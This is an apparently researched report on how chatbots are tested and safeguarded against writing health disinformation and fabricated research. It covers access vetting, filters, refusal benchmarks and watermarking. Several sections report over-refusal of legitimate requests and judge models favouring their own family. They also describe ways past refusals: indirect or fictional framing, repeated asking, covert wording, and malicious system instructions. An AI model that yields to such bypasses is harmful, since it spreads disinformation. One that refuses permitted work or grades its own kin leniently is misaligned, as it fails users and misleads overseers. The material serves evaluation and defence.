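OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier propaganda campaigns had used long articles. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported that a trial of longer outputs showed that the cap had little effect on violations of its rules. It also reported stopping hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not predicted or had not expected to be common. One such use was spam for dubious medical products, which is about the closest thing to scientific disinformation in OpenAI's account.

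OpenAI monitored what users did once they had access to find those who misused its models. As it grew more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, it ended the waiting list and let anyone in a supported country sign up.

### Identity checks and approved users in 2026

Some screening has since returned. In April 2025 OpenAI announced identity checks for organisations that wanted its most advanced models. Dataconomy (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules, and suggests that the company may also have wanted to stop rivals from copying its models. By late 2026, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for a government identity document, a selfie or business records before giving access to certain products or models. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks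 for "a few use cases", to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations.

These purposes are broad enough to include scientific disinformation, but neither company names it. The approved-user programmes have narrower aims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a model for biology and drug discovery that only vetted organisations can use, at first in the United States and since September 2026 worldwide. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers biological work with the company's general models. Individuals who join Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, must prove their identity and own a physical security key, and the models then refuse fewer of their requests.

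Google still limits access to Co-Scientist, a system in which several copies of its Gemini model propose scientific hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Google developed it with researchers from more than 100 institutions. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced in May 2026 that individual researchers could apply to use it through a tool called Hypothesis Generation, while companies such as Bayer Crop Science were trying a business version. Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation* directs people to a form for expressing interest and says that filling it in does not guarantee a place.

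| Programme | Who can get in | Misuse it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing legitimate research of public benefit, with secure systems and internal oversight | Biological misuse |
| Trusted Access for Biology | Organisations that prove their identity, affiliation and research purpose | Harmful biological activity |
| Daybreak | Individuals who pass identity and security checks, and approved organisations | Hacking |
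| Hypothesis Generation | Researchers whom Google selects | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and unethical research goals |

The emphasis on weapons is understandable. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) cites researchers' warnings that models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter control of such data. A fake cancer trial can also kill people, but it does so more slowly, and other scientists have some chance to expose it.

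Google's safeguards would therefore do little against fraud. Its filters screen for unethical research goals, but a fraudster can give Co-Scientist a legitimate goal, take the experimental plan it suggests, and report results without doing the experiment. Under Google's policy on intended use, researchers should verify every claim themselves, but this, like Galactica's warnings, helps only users who want the truth.

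### What vetting can do about false papers

All four programmes restrict unusual uses, such as advanced biological reasoning or help with hacking. Writing a plausible paper is a common use, since students, doctors and scientists use ordinary chatbots for scientific prose every day. A user who fails OpenAI's identity check keeps the access they already had.

A developer could in principle put scientific writing behind a similar check, but the check would test affiliation rather than honesty. The biology programme requires a real identity, a real institution and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A postdoctoral researcher who invents measurements meets all three requirements, as does a hospital doctor who buys a paper from a mill to win promotion. The people most likely to fail are independent researchers, patient groups and scientists at institutions with few administrators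 to fill in forms. Even for biology, where the case for vetting is much stronger, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

Anyone who was turned away could also use another model. The cost of rebuilding an old one falls quickly. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how to retrain the smallest GPT-2. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish their models. OpenAI at first admitted GPT-3's users a few at a time. Little more than two years later, in October 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, "before Stability or someone else does". Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which came to light in a lawsuit.

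Identity checks may still help against paper mills. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a mill that loses a verified account needs another person's documents to replace it. If the model it wants requires verification, this raises costs for a business that produces hundreds of papers, but it hardly affects someone who needs only one paper.

Limited access is more promising as a testing period. Before releasing a new model to everyone, a developer could ask specialists in research fraud to write fake trial reports with it, then show the reports to journal reviewers, much as researchers at Cornell showed GPT-2's articles to readers. OpenAI's four partners ran no such tests for science in 2019, when the model was too weak for them to matter much.

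Such a test would depend on who chose the testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that testers may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral board should choose the testers. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) proposed that outside reviewers might study the code of a smaller model and then vote on whether the developer should publish the larger one.

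## Health disinformation tests: how well chatbots refuse and filter

Since 2023, a group of researchers in Adelaide, Australia, has used tests of its own choosing to count how often popular, publicly available chatbots comply with requests to write health disinformation. Some chatbots refused every request, while others complied with most. One went from refusing every request to complying within about twelve weeks.

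### From request to answer

A hosted chatbot can stop a request for a false health article at three points: before the request reaches the model, when the model answers, and before the answer reaches the user.

Prompt filters are usually classifiers, small models that sort text into categories. The developer collects many requests, labels each acceptable or unacceptable, and trains the classifier to score new requests by how likely they are to be unacceptable. The developer sets a threshold, and the filter blocks every request that scores above it. Some filters redirect the request instead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*.

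Suppose a chatbot receives a million health requests a day, 1,000 of them attempts to get disinformation. With a low threshold, its filter might stop 95% of the attempts (950) and wrongly block 2% of the other requests (nearly 20,000). With a higher threshold, it might wrongly block only 0.1% of the other requests (about 1,000) but stop 60% of the attempts, so 400 would succeed. A poor classifier can make many errors of both kinds, and improving it reduces both. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a study of AI in cancer care, cites an earlier benchmark in which models complied with harmful medical requests and also refused safe ones.

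A request that gets past the filter reaches the main model, which may refuse it. Developers teach refusal during fine-tuning by showing the model requests it should decline, with suitable replies, and then rewarding or penalising its answers to many more requests. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of the harm chatbots do by withholding medical help, describes the resulting reward signal as penalising dangerous content. The developer sets the threshold for refusal indirectly, through its choice of examples and how heavily it penalises a harmful answer compared with an unhelpful one. If the penalty is too light, the model writes the false article, but if it is too heavy, the model may also refuse a nurse who asks where the myth came from, and correcting this takes more training. A model can also decline less bluntly by redirecting the conversation, which *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) also counts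 as a refusal.

Developers build output filters much like prompt filters, but train them on answers. An output filter can catch a false claim even if the request looked innocent. However, the developer has already paid to generate the answer, and the user has to wait for the check. The filter's threshold is also hard to set, because an article debunking a myth shares much of its wording with one promoting it. A threshold low enough to block the myth can also block the debunking.

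### The 2023 tests

Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, tested five chatbots in September 2023. They sent each chatbot 40 direct requests for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts, Google's Bard wrote 37 in 23 minutes, and HuggingChat, which ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, wrote 36. The posts contained invented testimonials from doctors and patients, and most of their references were fabricated. The three chatbots refused only seven of 120 requests, so a user could get past a refusal just by asking again.

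Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 2 refused all 40 requests. The researchers then sent each chatbot 80 indirect requests, which asked for the same content under a pretext, and both refused those too.

The design also gave some idea of where the safeguards were. Copilot refused every request and ChatGPT refused none, though both ran OpenAI's GPT-4, so Microsoft had probably added its own protections. Claude 2, which the researchers had tested through Poe, a website that offers models from several companies, also refused on Anthropic's own site, while Llama 2 complied on Poe. Menz and colleagues concluded that the protection belonged to Claude 2. The comparison rules out Poe as the source of the refusals, but it can't separate trained refusals from a filter on Anthropic's servers, since requests from both websites would have passed through that filter.

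In December the group repeated the tests with fewer requests and more topics. Claude 2 still refused everything, but Copilot now wrote the cancer posts when asked directly. ChatGPT had improved a little and now wrote them only in response to indirect requests. Bard, now using a newer model called Gemini Pro, still wrote them when asked directly. But it refused to claim that vaccines cause autism or that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, perhaps because Google had prepared for the most notorious claims.

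The researchers could not tell whether Microsoft had weakened Copilot's safeguards on purpose. None of the developers' websites described the safeguards their chatbots were supposed to have. When the group reported the September failures, Anthropic and Poe, whose product had passed, confirmed receipt, but the developers of the three chatbots that had failed did not.

### Six platforms in November 2025

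In a larger test from 27 to 30 November 2025, the group sent 90 requests to each of six platforms (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). The requests covered the four claims already mentioned, plus the claims that sugar causes cancer and that genetically modified foods are a means of population control. Thirty requests were direct and sixty were indirect, split evenly between what the researchers call "characterization" and "fictionalization". Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

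| Platform (model) | Direct, of 30 | Characterization, of 30 | Fictionalization, of 30 | Total, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

Gemini did about as badly as Copilot across all 90 requests, though on the direct requests alone it looks as safe as ChatGPT and Claude. Modi and colleagues infer that Gemini's safeguards responded mainly to the wording of a request and much less to its content. Grok's results are harder to explain, since it produced less disinformation in response to characterization than to direct requests.

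The perfect scores don't prove that ChatGPT and Claude never fail. If the 90 attempts were independent, a chatbot that failed 3.3% of the time would still show no failures about one time in twenty. A 3% failure rate may be enough for someone who needs only one disinformation article.

Copilot refused all 120 requests in September 2023 but complied with 60 out of 90 in 2025. The 2026 paper presents the drop in refusals as a decline between 2023 and 2025, but the December 2023 results show that most or all of it happened in the first twelve weeks. Copilot was much stricter than ChatGPT in 2023, but by 2025, when they ran closely related OpenAI models, ChatGPT was the stricter one and refused every request. A developer that supplies its model to other companies therefore can't assume that test results for its own product apply to theirs.

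ChatGPT's improvement may look larger than it was because the scoring changed. In September 2023, ChatGPT added a disclaimer to 37 of its 40 posts that the content was fictional or that readers should check with a doctor. Menz and colleagues still counted those posts as disinformation, which was reasonable because the disclaimer came at the end and was easy to delete. Under the 2025 rule, any post with a clear warning that it was inaccurate would have counted as a success.

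### Chatbots built to mislead

In these tests the deceiver was the person typing, but a deceiver can also build a health chatbot for other people to use. Companies that build products on a hosted model connect to it through a programming interface and supply standing instructions, which users normally never see. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, used such instructions to tell five models to answer health questions falsely in an authoritative, scientific tone.

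They then asked each model the same ten questions twice. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information* reports that the questions were ones an ordinary patient might ask, such as whether vaccines are safe or whether 5G causes infertility. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times, for a total of 88 false answers out of 100. They also found they could set up a similar chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT.

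A prompt filter that checked only the patient's question would detect no problem, so the researchers called for developers to screen outputs, where the falsehood is obvious.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, caution that the 88% figure applies only to the model versions and instructions tested and is not an error rate for normal use. It is also hard to compare with the results from November 2025. Claude produced disinformation in 40% of answers in one study and none in the other, but the model version, date and type of request all differed, so it is unclear whether the programming interface caused the difference.

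### Persistent requests to DeepSeek and GPT models

Doctors at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing led a test of how chatbots respond when a user persists after a refusal. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with five versions of OpenAI's models, reached through ChatGPT or Copilot. The researchers wrote one misleading statement for each of 14 medical specialties and asked the models for a scientific-sounding defence of it, with two references. Each model received 50 such tasks. If a model refused, the researchers made up to three indirect requests.

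Of the 350 tasks, the models completed 126 when asked directly and another 174 after indirect requests. They held out in only 50, or 14%. The order of the models depended on when the counting stopped:

| Model | Complied with the direct request, of 50 | Complied by the last attempt, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 50 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning, through Copilot | 19 | 35 |

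DeepSeek-R1 did better than the Copilot model on direct requests but far worse by the end. The researchers also checked 600 references from the seven models. They could not find 56% of them, and another 8.5% were real but did not support the claim.

The results for false claims are less solid than one would expect from 350 tasks, because the team reused the same 14 statements across the 50 tasks. Some statements were also debatable, such as the claim that coffee is bad for the heart, and a model that argues for that has hardly produced disinformation. Others, such as the claim that smoking is good for health, were plainly false.

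DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and by May 2025 more than 820 Chinese hospitals had deployed them. The researchers tested DeepSeek's hosted service, so the results don't show how those hospitals' systems behave. A hospital that runs its own copy has only the model's trained refusals unless it adds its own filters. Those refusals may be weak. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models harmful instructions for a simulated care robot. The median open-weight model complied with 72.8% of them, compared with 23.7% for the median proprietary model.

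### False claims in clinical language

Refusals and filters aimed at false claims work only if the program can recognise that a claim is false. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They asked models to spot false medical claims in three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation, health myths from social media, and short cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the study used nine models and over a million prompts, but the trade-press summary *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts.

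The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), they accepted almost 47% of those in the hospital notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. The models were also more likely to accept a claim if the prompt said a senior clinician endorsed it. Malkoç proposed, but did not test, that clinical vocabulary makes people less critical, and this seems to be true of language models at least.

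The difference between the sources could have another cause. Myths from Reddit are probably in the training data along with their rebuttals, whereas the doctors made up the recommendations in the notes. Either way, a filter would be more likely to miss a new falsehood in a clinical style than a familiar myth.

Larger models also tended to accept fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% of them on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted under 25%. Developers prefer small filters because every request has to pass through them. A small classifier trained for the task may do better than a small general model, but one that has to judge whether medical claims are true could well need to be larger and more expensive.

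### Testing before release

A developer can run the Adelaide group's test before release with little effort. In November 2025, one researcher submitted all 540 requests by hand in four days. Choosing the requests is the hard part. If Google had run only the 30 direct ones, it would have found no failures in Gemini 3.0 Pro and might have concluded that the model was ready.

Repeated attempts should count as well. Copilot refused 16 of its 30 direct requests in 2025, a rate of 53%. If each attempt were independent, a user who asked five times would succeed with probability

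1 − 0.53⁵ ≈ 0.96.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because a chatbot may refuse some topics consistently. A developer can measure this by sending the same request many times. The developer would also need to test every product that uses the model, including the programming interface, and check that the safeguards still let legitimate questions through.

Such results go out of date quickly, and Copilot's held for less than twelve weeks. Yang and colleagues published theirs in November 2026, twenty months after the tests, when the models were badly out of date. Studies of models released in 2026 have mostly measured other things, such as how Claude Fable 5's filters treat ordinary health questions, so the November 2025 figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. A developer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the filters or the standing instructions. Modi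 and colleagues add that commercial changes, such as introducing advertising, could alter a company's incentives to keep its safeguards strict.

The Adelaide tests were in English only, and refusal rates can vary by language even for harmless questions. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages and found that GPT-4o refused none in English but 2% in Zulu. The Adelaide tests also measured only whether a chatbot would write disinformation. Baydili and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the text would spread or change what anyone does.

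The choice of topics probably made the chatbots look better than they would against a serious fraudster. All six claims were well known, and scientists had published extensive evidence against most of them, so a model could recognise the falsehood from its training. It could not recognise an invented trial of a new drug in the same way.

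## Requests for fabricated research: telling fraud from ordinary scientific work

Suppose two doctors each paste a table of tumour measurements into a chatbot and ask it to write the results section of a paper. One measured 120 patients and the other made the numbers up. The requests look the same, so a model or filter that is given only the text will refuse honest and dishonest doctors at the same rate.

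This makes fabricated research harder to block than the well-known health myths in the Adelaide tests. Nothing in the conversation shows that the second doctor's patients are invented. A model might detect implausibly good results or unnatural-looking digits, but a careful fraudster avoids both.

Evidence from outside the text can help identify fabrication. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, looks for it in AI-generated papers by treating each numerical result and figure label as a separate claim and checking it against the paper's code. This suits computational research, where the code is supposed to have produced the numbers. The nearest equivalent for a clinical trial would be the hospital's records, which a chatbot's developer normally cannot see.

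Many requests look fraudulent because the user asks the model to invent measurements or leave out the patients who got worse, but the purpose may still be honest. Lecturers make up trial results for statistics exercises, and programmers use fake data to test their analysis software before the real data arrive.

### From demonstrations to counts

The first warnings were single demonstrations, and Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) describe two from 2023 in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*. Martin Májovský and colleagues got ChatGPT to write a convincing but fabricated medical article, and Andrea Taloni and colleagues used a language model to create a fake clinical-trial dataset that supported a false conclusion. The dataset was arguably more worrying, because an editor who suspects a paper may ask for the raw data. Neither demonstration showed how often a chatbot would refuse.

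In January 2026 Alexander Alemi, an AI researcher, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, published a test that did count refusals, the Academic Fraud Inclination Metric (AFIM). Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, which first appeared in *Nature*, describes the method. Alemi and Ginsparg gave 13 models five classes of request, ranging in malice from amateurs' questions about where to post their own theories to requests from users who openly wanted to commit fraud. Another model then judged how far each answer helped.

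GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. When the simulated user kept the exchange going with simple replies, such as asking to hear more, all 13 models eventually helped with some requests. Versions of Claude resisted repeated requests best, while versions of Grok and early versions of GPT resisted least. Matt Spick, a biomedical scientist at the University of Surrey, told the magazine that guard rails are easy to get around, especially when developers make their models agreeable to keep users engaged.

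Alemi works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, though he did the project in a personal capacity. Claude, through Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, did most of the design and ran most of the experiment in which it came top. This could have unintentionally tilted the result, for instance if Claude Code worded the requests in ways that Claude's refusal training covers well. However, Claude also did well in tests by researchers in Adelaide and Colorado, so its lead is probably real.

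The finding that every model helped is weaker than it sounds, partly because some requests did not involve fraud. An amateur with a theory of gravity is not committing fraud, though Alemi would prefer that such people not submit to arXiv. The test also counted as help any information that could let users carry out a request themselves. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity specialist, thinks such suggestions matter because they can eventually help someone produce a fake paper.

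Anthropic ran a similar test with a stricter criterion before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), a public account of its abilities and safety tests, describes simulated users ranging from a curious non-scientist to a deliberate fraudster. Anthropic counted a failure only when a model began to write content that could be used for fraud. Opus 4.6 failed on one of 90 prompts, or about 1%, though with so few prompts its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Scientific American reports a failure rate of more than 30% for Grok-3.

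Anthropic also told the simulated user to contribute no ideas and do none of the work. A competent fraudster would bring a finished table of invented data and ask only for the prose. The 1% therefore measures how often Claude would do most of the work of a fraud, and a model could score well on this test while still helping to write up many invented tables.

Anthropic included the same test in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but seems to have dropped it from later ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has no section on junk science, and neither do the cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. On misuse more broadly, the July *System Card* reports that Opus 5 cooperated less than any other model the company had tested, but the September *System Card* reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more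 readily than Opus 5 did. A researcher's assurance that the numbers are real is a similar claim.

### SciIntBench: the same misconduct in four wordings

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a larger test from the University of Colorado Boulder, came out in May 2026. It uses 270 research scenarios from machine learning, biomedicine and the social sciences. They cover ten kinds of problem, including fabrication, plagiarism, authorship, peer review and privacy. Each scenario has five versions. Four ask for help with the same misconduct, each less openly than the last, and the fifth asks for legitimate help in the same situation. The researchers put the resulting 1,350 prompts to 16 models from six companies.

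| How openly the request described the misconduct | Refused |
|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.4% |
| Overt | 55.5% |
| Covert | 45.4% |
| Most covert | 28.3% |

A covert request might ask for help to strengthen a paper's story by giving less weight to an awkward finding. Meguimtsop and colleagues point out that researchers often justify questionable practices to themselves in such terms, so the models did worst on the requests they are most likely to receive. A deliberate fraudster would also have reason to use this wording.

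The user's apparent intent also made a difference. Oddly, among the most overt requests, the models refused 90.5% of those from naive or misguided users but only 76.2% of those that were explicitly dishonest. They refused fewest, 71.6%, when the user wanted a shortcut because of pressure or convenience. Misguided users probably have the most to gain from an explanation, which a flat refusal doesn't provide.

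The models refused requests involving human or animal subjects or peer review more often than requests involving fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. This may be because harm to patients resembles the dangers developers usually train models to avoid, while a request for an invented table resembles ordinary office work. In most of the six companies' model families, newer models refused more than older ones, but covertly worded requests still succeeded more often than overt ones.

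These percentages cover more than scientific disinformation, since a paper with a falsely added author can still report sound findings.

### Using a model as judge

The 16 models gave 21,600 answers, too many for a small team to read carefully, so the researchers had another model classify each answer as compliance or refusal, using definitions they supplied. AFIM and Anthropic's test also used model judges. This method is cheap and fast, but a judge can make mistakes or favour answers from models in its own family.

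Anthropic's judge was Claude Opus 4.5, so one Claude model was grading another. Anthropic had checked for favouritism by asking several models to score the safety of transcripts from 0 to 10 after telling them that either Claude or a rival had written each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when they believed the author was Claude. Opus 4.5's scores differed by less than 0.2 points. But an unrelated model had written all the transcripts, so the check measured only the effect of the label. A judge might still recognise and favour Claude's style.

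Meguimtsop and colleagues used two judges from competing companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and had three people label 1,000 of the answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judges scored 0.857 and 0.868 against the people's consensus, while pairs of people scored between 0.852 and 0.894 against each other, so the judges were about as reliable as another person. GPT-5.5 did put the refusal rate of OpenAI's models about one percentage point higher than the Claude judge did, but that difference is negligible compared with a drop from 79.4% to 28.3%.

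A judge of this kind is no better at distinguishing real tables from fabricated ones than the model it evaluates. It works in a benchmark because the researchers wrote the requests and know which ones ask for misconduct. A developer using the same judge on its customers' conversations would not have that information.

### Recognition without refusal

In November 2026 two of the three researchers published the follow-up, which tried to explain why models comply. One of them, Daniel Acuna, is affiliated with ReviewerZero AI, a research-integrity company that might benefit if people worry more about such fraud. The two researchers used eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with older ones such as GPT-4o that had done badly before.

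Researchers first asked each model whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct. They then made the request itself in a separate conversation. The models recognised 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct but refused only about a third of them. Across all the misconduct requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% of those it had recognised, and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

Meguimtsop and Acuna cite some explanations from earlier research. Alexander Wei and colleagues argued that safety training fails when it conflicts with the training to be helpful, or when a request falls outside the situations it covered. A study of open-weight models found that they represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so either can be present without the other. However, the two conversations were separate, so the follow-up cannot show that a model recognises the problem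 while writing the fraudulent text.

The 91% also overstates how well the models distinguished misconduct from legitimate work, because they labeled about one in four legitimate requests as misconduct too. Giving them explicit principles of research conduct did not improve this. The legitimate requests were deliberately ambiguous, which may explain part of the problem, although human annotators mostly agreed that the requests were harmless. Asking a model whether something is misconduct may also make it more likely to label it that way.

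The researchers then rewrote some of the misconduct requests, changing one feature at a time. Refusals rose from 52% to 88% when they replaced an instruction with a question about whether the act was acceptable. That increase is less meaningful than it looks because a model can answer such a question by saying no, and nobody tested whether it would still decline if the user then gave the instruction. Stating the facts that the text would hide raised refusals from 49% to 65%, and stating the user's personal motive raised them from 55% to 63%.

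The refusal rate was three points lower when the stated goal was changed from misleading readers to improving the document, but only 13 of these rewrites passed the researchers' checks, so the difference could be chance. Across the full set of requests, refusal rates were about seven points lower for text that could be accurate but mislead by omission than for comparable false content. For example, a shortened methods section that no longer mentions synthetic images looks like ordinary editing.

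### Two added instructions

Meguimtsop and Acuna also tried two changes to the models' standing instructions. In one, the assessment, they told the model to state whether a request would assist misconduct or a questionable research practice before responding. In the other, the reminder, they listed ten principles of responsible research and told the model not to help with anything that violated them.

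| Requests refused | No added instruction | Assessment | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misconduct requests | 58% | 87% | 86% |
| Most covert misconduct requests | 33% | 76% | 71% |
| Legitimate requests (false refusals) | 2% | 6% | 4% |

Either change takes minutes to make and needs no retraining. A university that offers staff a chatbot built on a hosted model could itself add the reminder. The effect varied widely between models. With the assessment, refusals of the most covert requests rose from 8.5% to 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 5.6% to 31.1% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the instruction out. So can a business customer that writes its own standing instructions, unless the developer adds the text to every request.

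In coding, similar additions do not seem to have made the model less helpful. Anthropic added instructions to Claude Code, along with a reminder to consider whether each file the model read was malicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of malicious requests rose from 79.3% to 99.4%, while its success rate on legitimate and dual-use tasks also rose, from 88.5% to 91.8%. One reason for the difference may be that harmful code is often visible in the file, so telling the model to look harder helps, whereas looking harder at an invented table of tumour sizes reveals much less.

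### The arithmetic of false refusals

If most people who ask for help with science are honest, a rise in false refusals from 2% to 6% can affect far more requests than a rise in correct refusals from 58% to 87%. Nobody knows what share of such requests involve misconduct, but if we assume it is 1%, a million requests would include 10,000 for misconduct and 990,000 honest ones.

| Refused, per million requests | No added instruction | Assessment | Reminder |
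|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct requests, of 10,000 | 5,800 | 8,700 | 8,600 |
| Honest requests, of 990,000 | 19,800 | 59,400 | 39,600 |

The assessment stops 2,900 more misconduct requests and wrongly refuses 39,600 more honest ones, or about 14 honest requests for each extra misconduct request. The reminder stops 2,800 more and wrongly refuses 19,800 more, a ratio of about seven to one. More generally, if *m* is the share of requests that involve misconduct, *r* the rise in correct refusals and *f* the rise in false ones, the number of honest requests refused for each extra misconduct request stopped is

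(f / r) × (1 − m) / m.

For the assessment, *f*/*r* is 0.04/0.29, or about 0.14. If about 12% of requests involve misconduct, the assessment refuses one honest request for each extra misconduct request it stops. If the share is one in a thousand, it refuses nearly 140.

On these figures the reminder is clearly the better choice, since switching to the assessment would stop another 100 misconduct requests but also refuse another 19,800 honest ones. But the false-refusal rates come from 270 legitimate requests put to eight models, so the two-point difference between the instructions is only about 43 answers. A developer would want a larger sample before relying on that difference.

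Honest users probably lose less than the table implies. The legitimate requests in SciIntBench all came from situations where misconduct was tempting, and a chatbot is unlikely to refuse somebody who wants a reference list formatted. A wrongful refusal also tends to waste only a few minutes, while a fabricated cancer trial can mislead doctors for years, so seven wrongful refusals for each extra fraud prevented might be worthwhile. However, a fraudster who meets a refusal can reword the request or open another chatbot, so the instructions may stop a request without stopping the paper. The reminder still looks worth adding to a general-purpose chatbot because it takes little effort to try.

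Safeguards and refusals can also hinder people who study misconduct and safety. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite 200 of their test requests, its safeguards blocked 40 of them. Anthropic found that its Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and it reduced this to 14% with Opus 4.6. It traced many of these refusals to wording that is common in attempts at misuse, such as a long explanation of why the request is legitimate. A scientist who explains why they need fake trial data for a class could be refused for the same reason.

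### Correcting the request or asking about the data

A model can also do more than refuse a doubtful request. In SciIntBench, most refusals included a correction that pointed the user to a legitimate alternative. The share was 67.8% for the most covert requests and 78.3% for the most overt ones. A model could go further and do the honest part of the job. If a user wants a methods section that hides a weakness, the model can write one that states the weakness and explain why readers need to know about it.

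For a misguided researcher, this is better than a refusal because the paper improves and the researcher learns the rule. Someone acting in bad faith can no longer claim that nobody told them the rule, but they can still delete the extra sentence, just as users could delete the disclaimers ChatGPT attached to its false health posts in 2023.

When it is unclear where the data came from, the model can reply with questions about which hospital ran the trial, whether an ethics committee approved it and whether it has a registration number. An honest doctor can answer in a sentence, so the model could question users far more often than it could reasonably refuse them. In the calculation above, brief questions would replace the 39,600 extra refusals. A chatbot with web search could also check that the registration exists and matches the reported drug and number of patients.

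The doctor with the invented table can lie when asked where the data came from, and a real registration number does not prove that the results are real. A false answer would still be good evidence of intent in a misconduct investigation, provided the developer had kept the conversation and investigators could obtain it.

When a user openly asks for invented data, a developer could have the model provide it with a clear label, such as a column that marks every row as simulated. The data would be just as useful to lecturers and programmers. A fraudster could delete the column in seconds, so the label mostly prevents accidents, such as a colleague finding the file a year later and mistaking it for data from a real trial.

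None of the 2026 tests measured how people react to corrections or questions of this kind. A developer could find out fairly easily by responding to some users this way and refusing others, then counting how many users supplied the missing information, gave up, or tried again without the incriminating detail.

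## SynthID-Text: watermarking generated text

Refusals and filters are no use once a chatbot has written a false paper, but a watermark hidden in the choice of words may still help someone recognise the text. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, is the best-documented example in commercial use. OpenAI had a text watermark ready by about 2023 but did not start marking ChatGPT's text until October 2026.

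### How a secret key affects the choice of words

At each step, a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability, and a random number determines which one it uses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and most readers would not care which. A watermark uses a secret key to make many such small choices, so that anyone with the key can later check whether the words match it.

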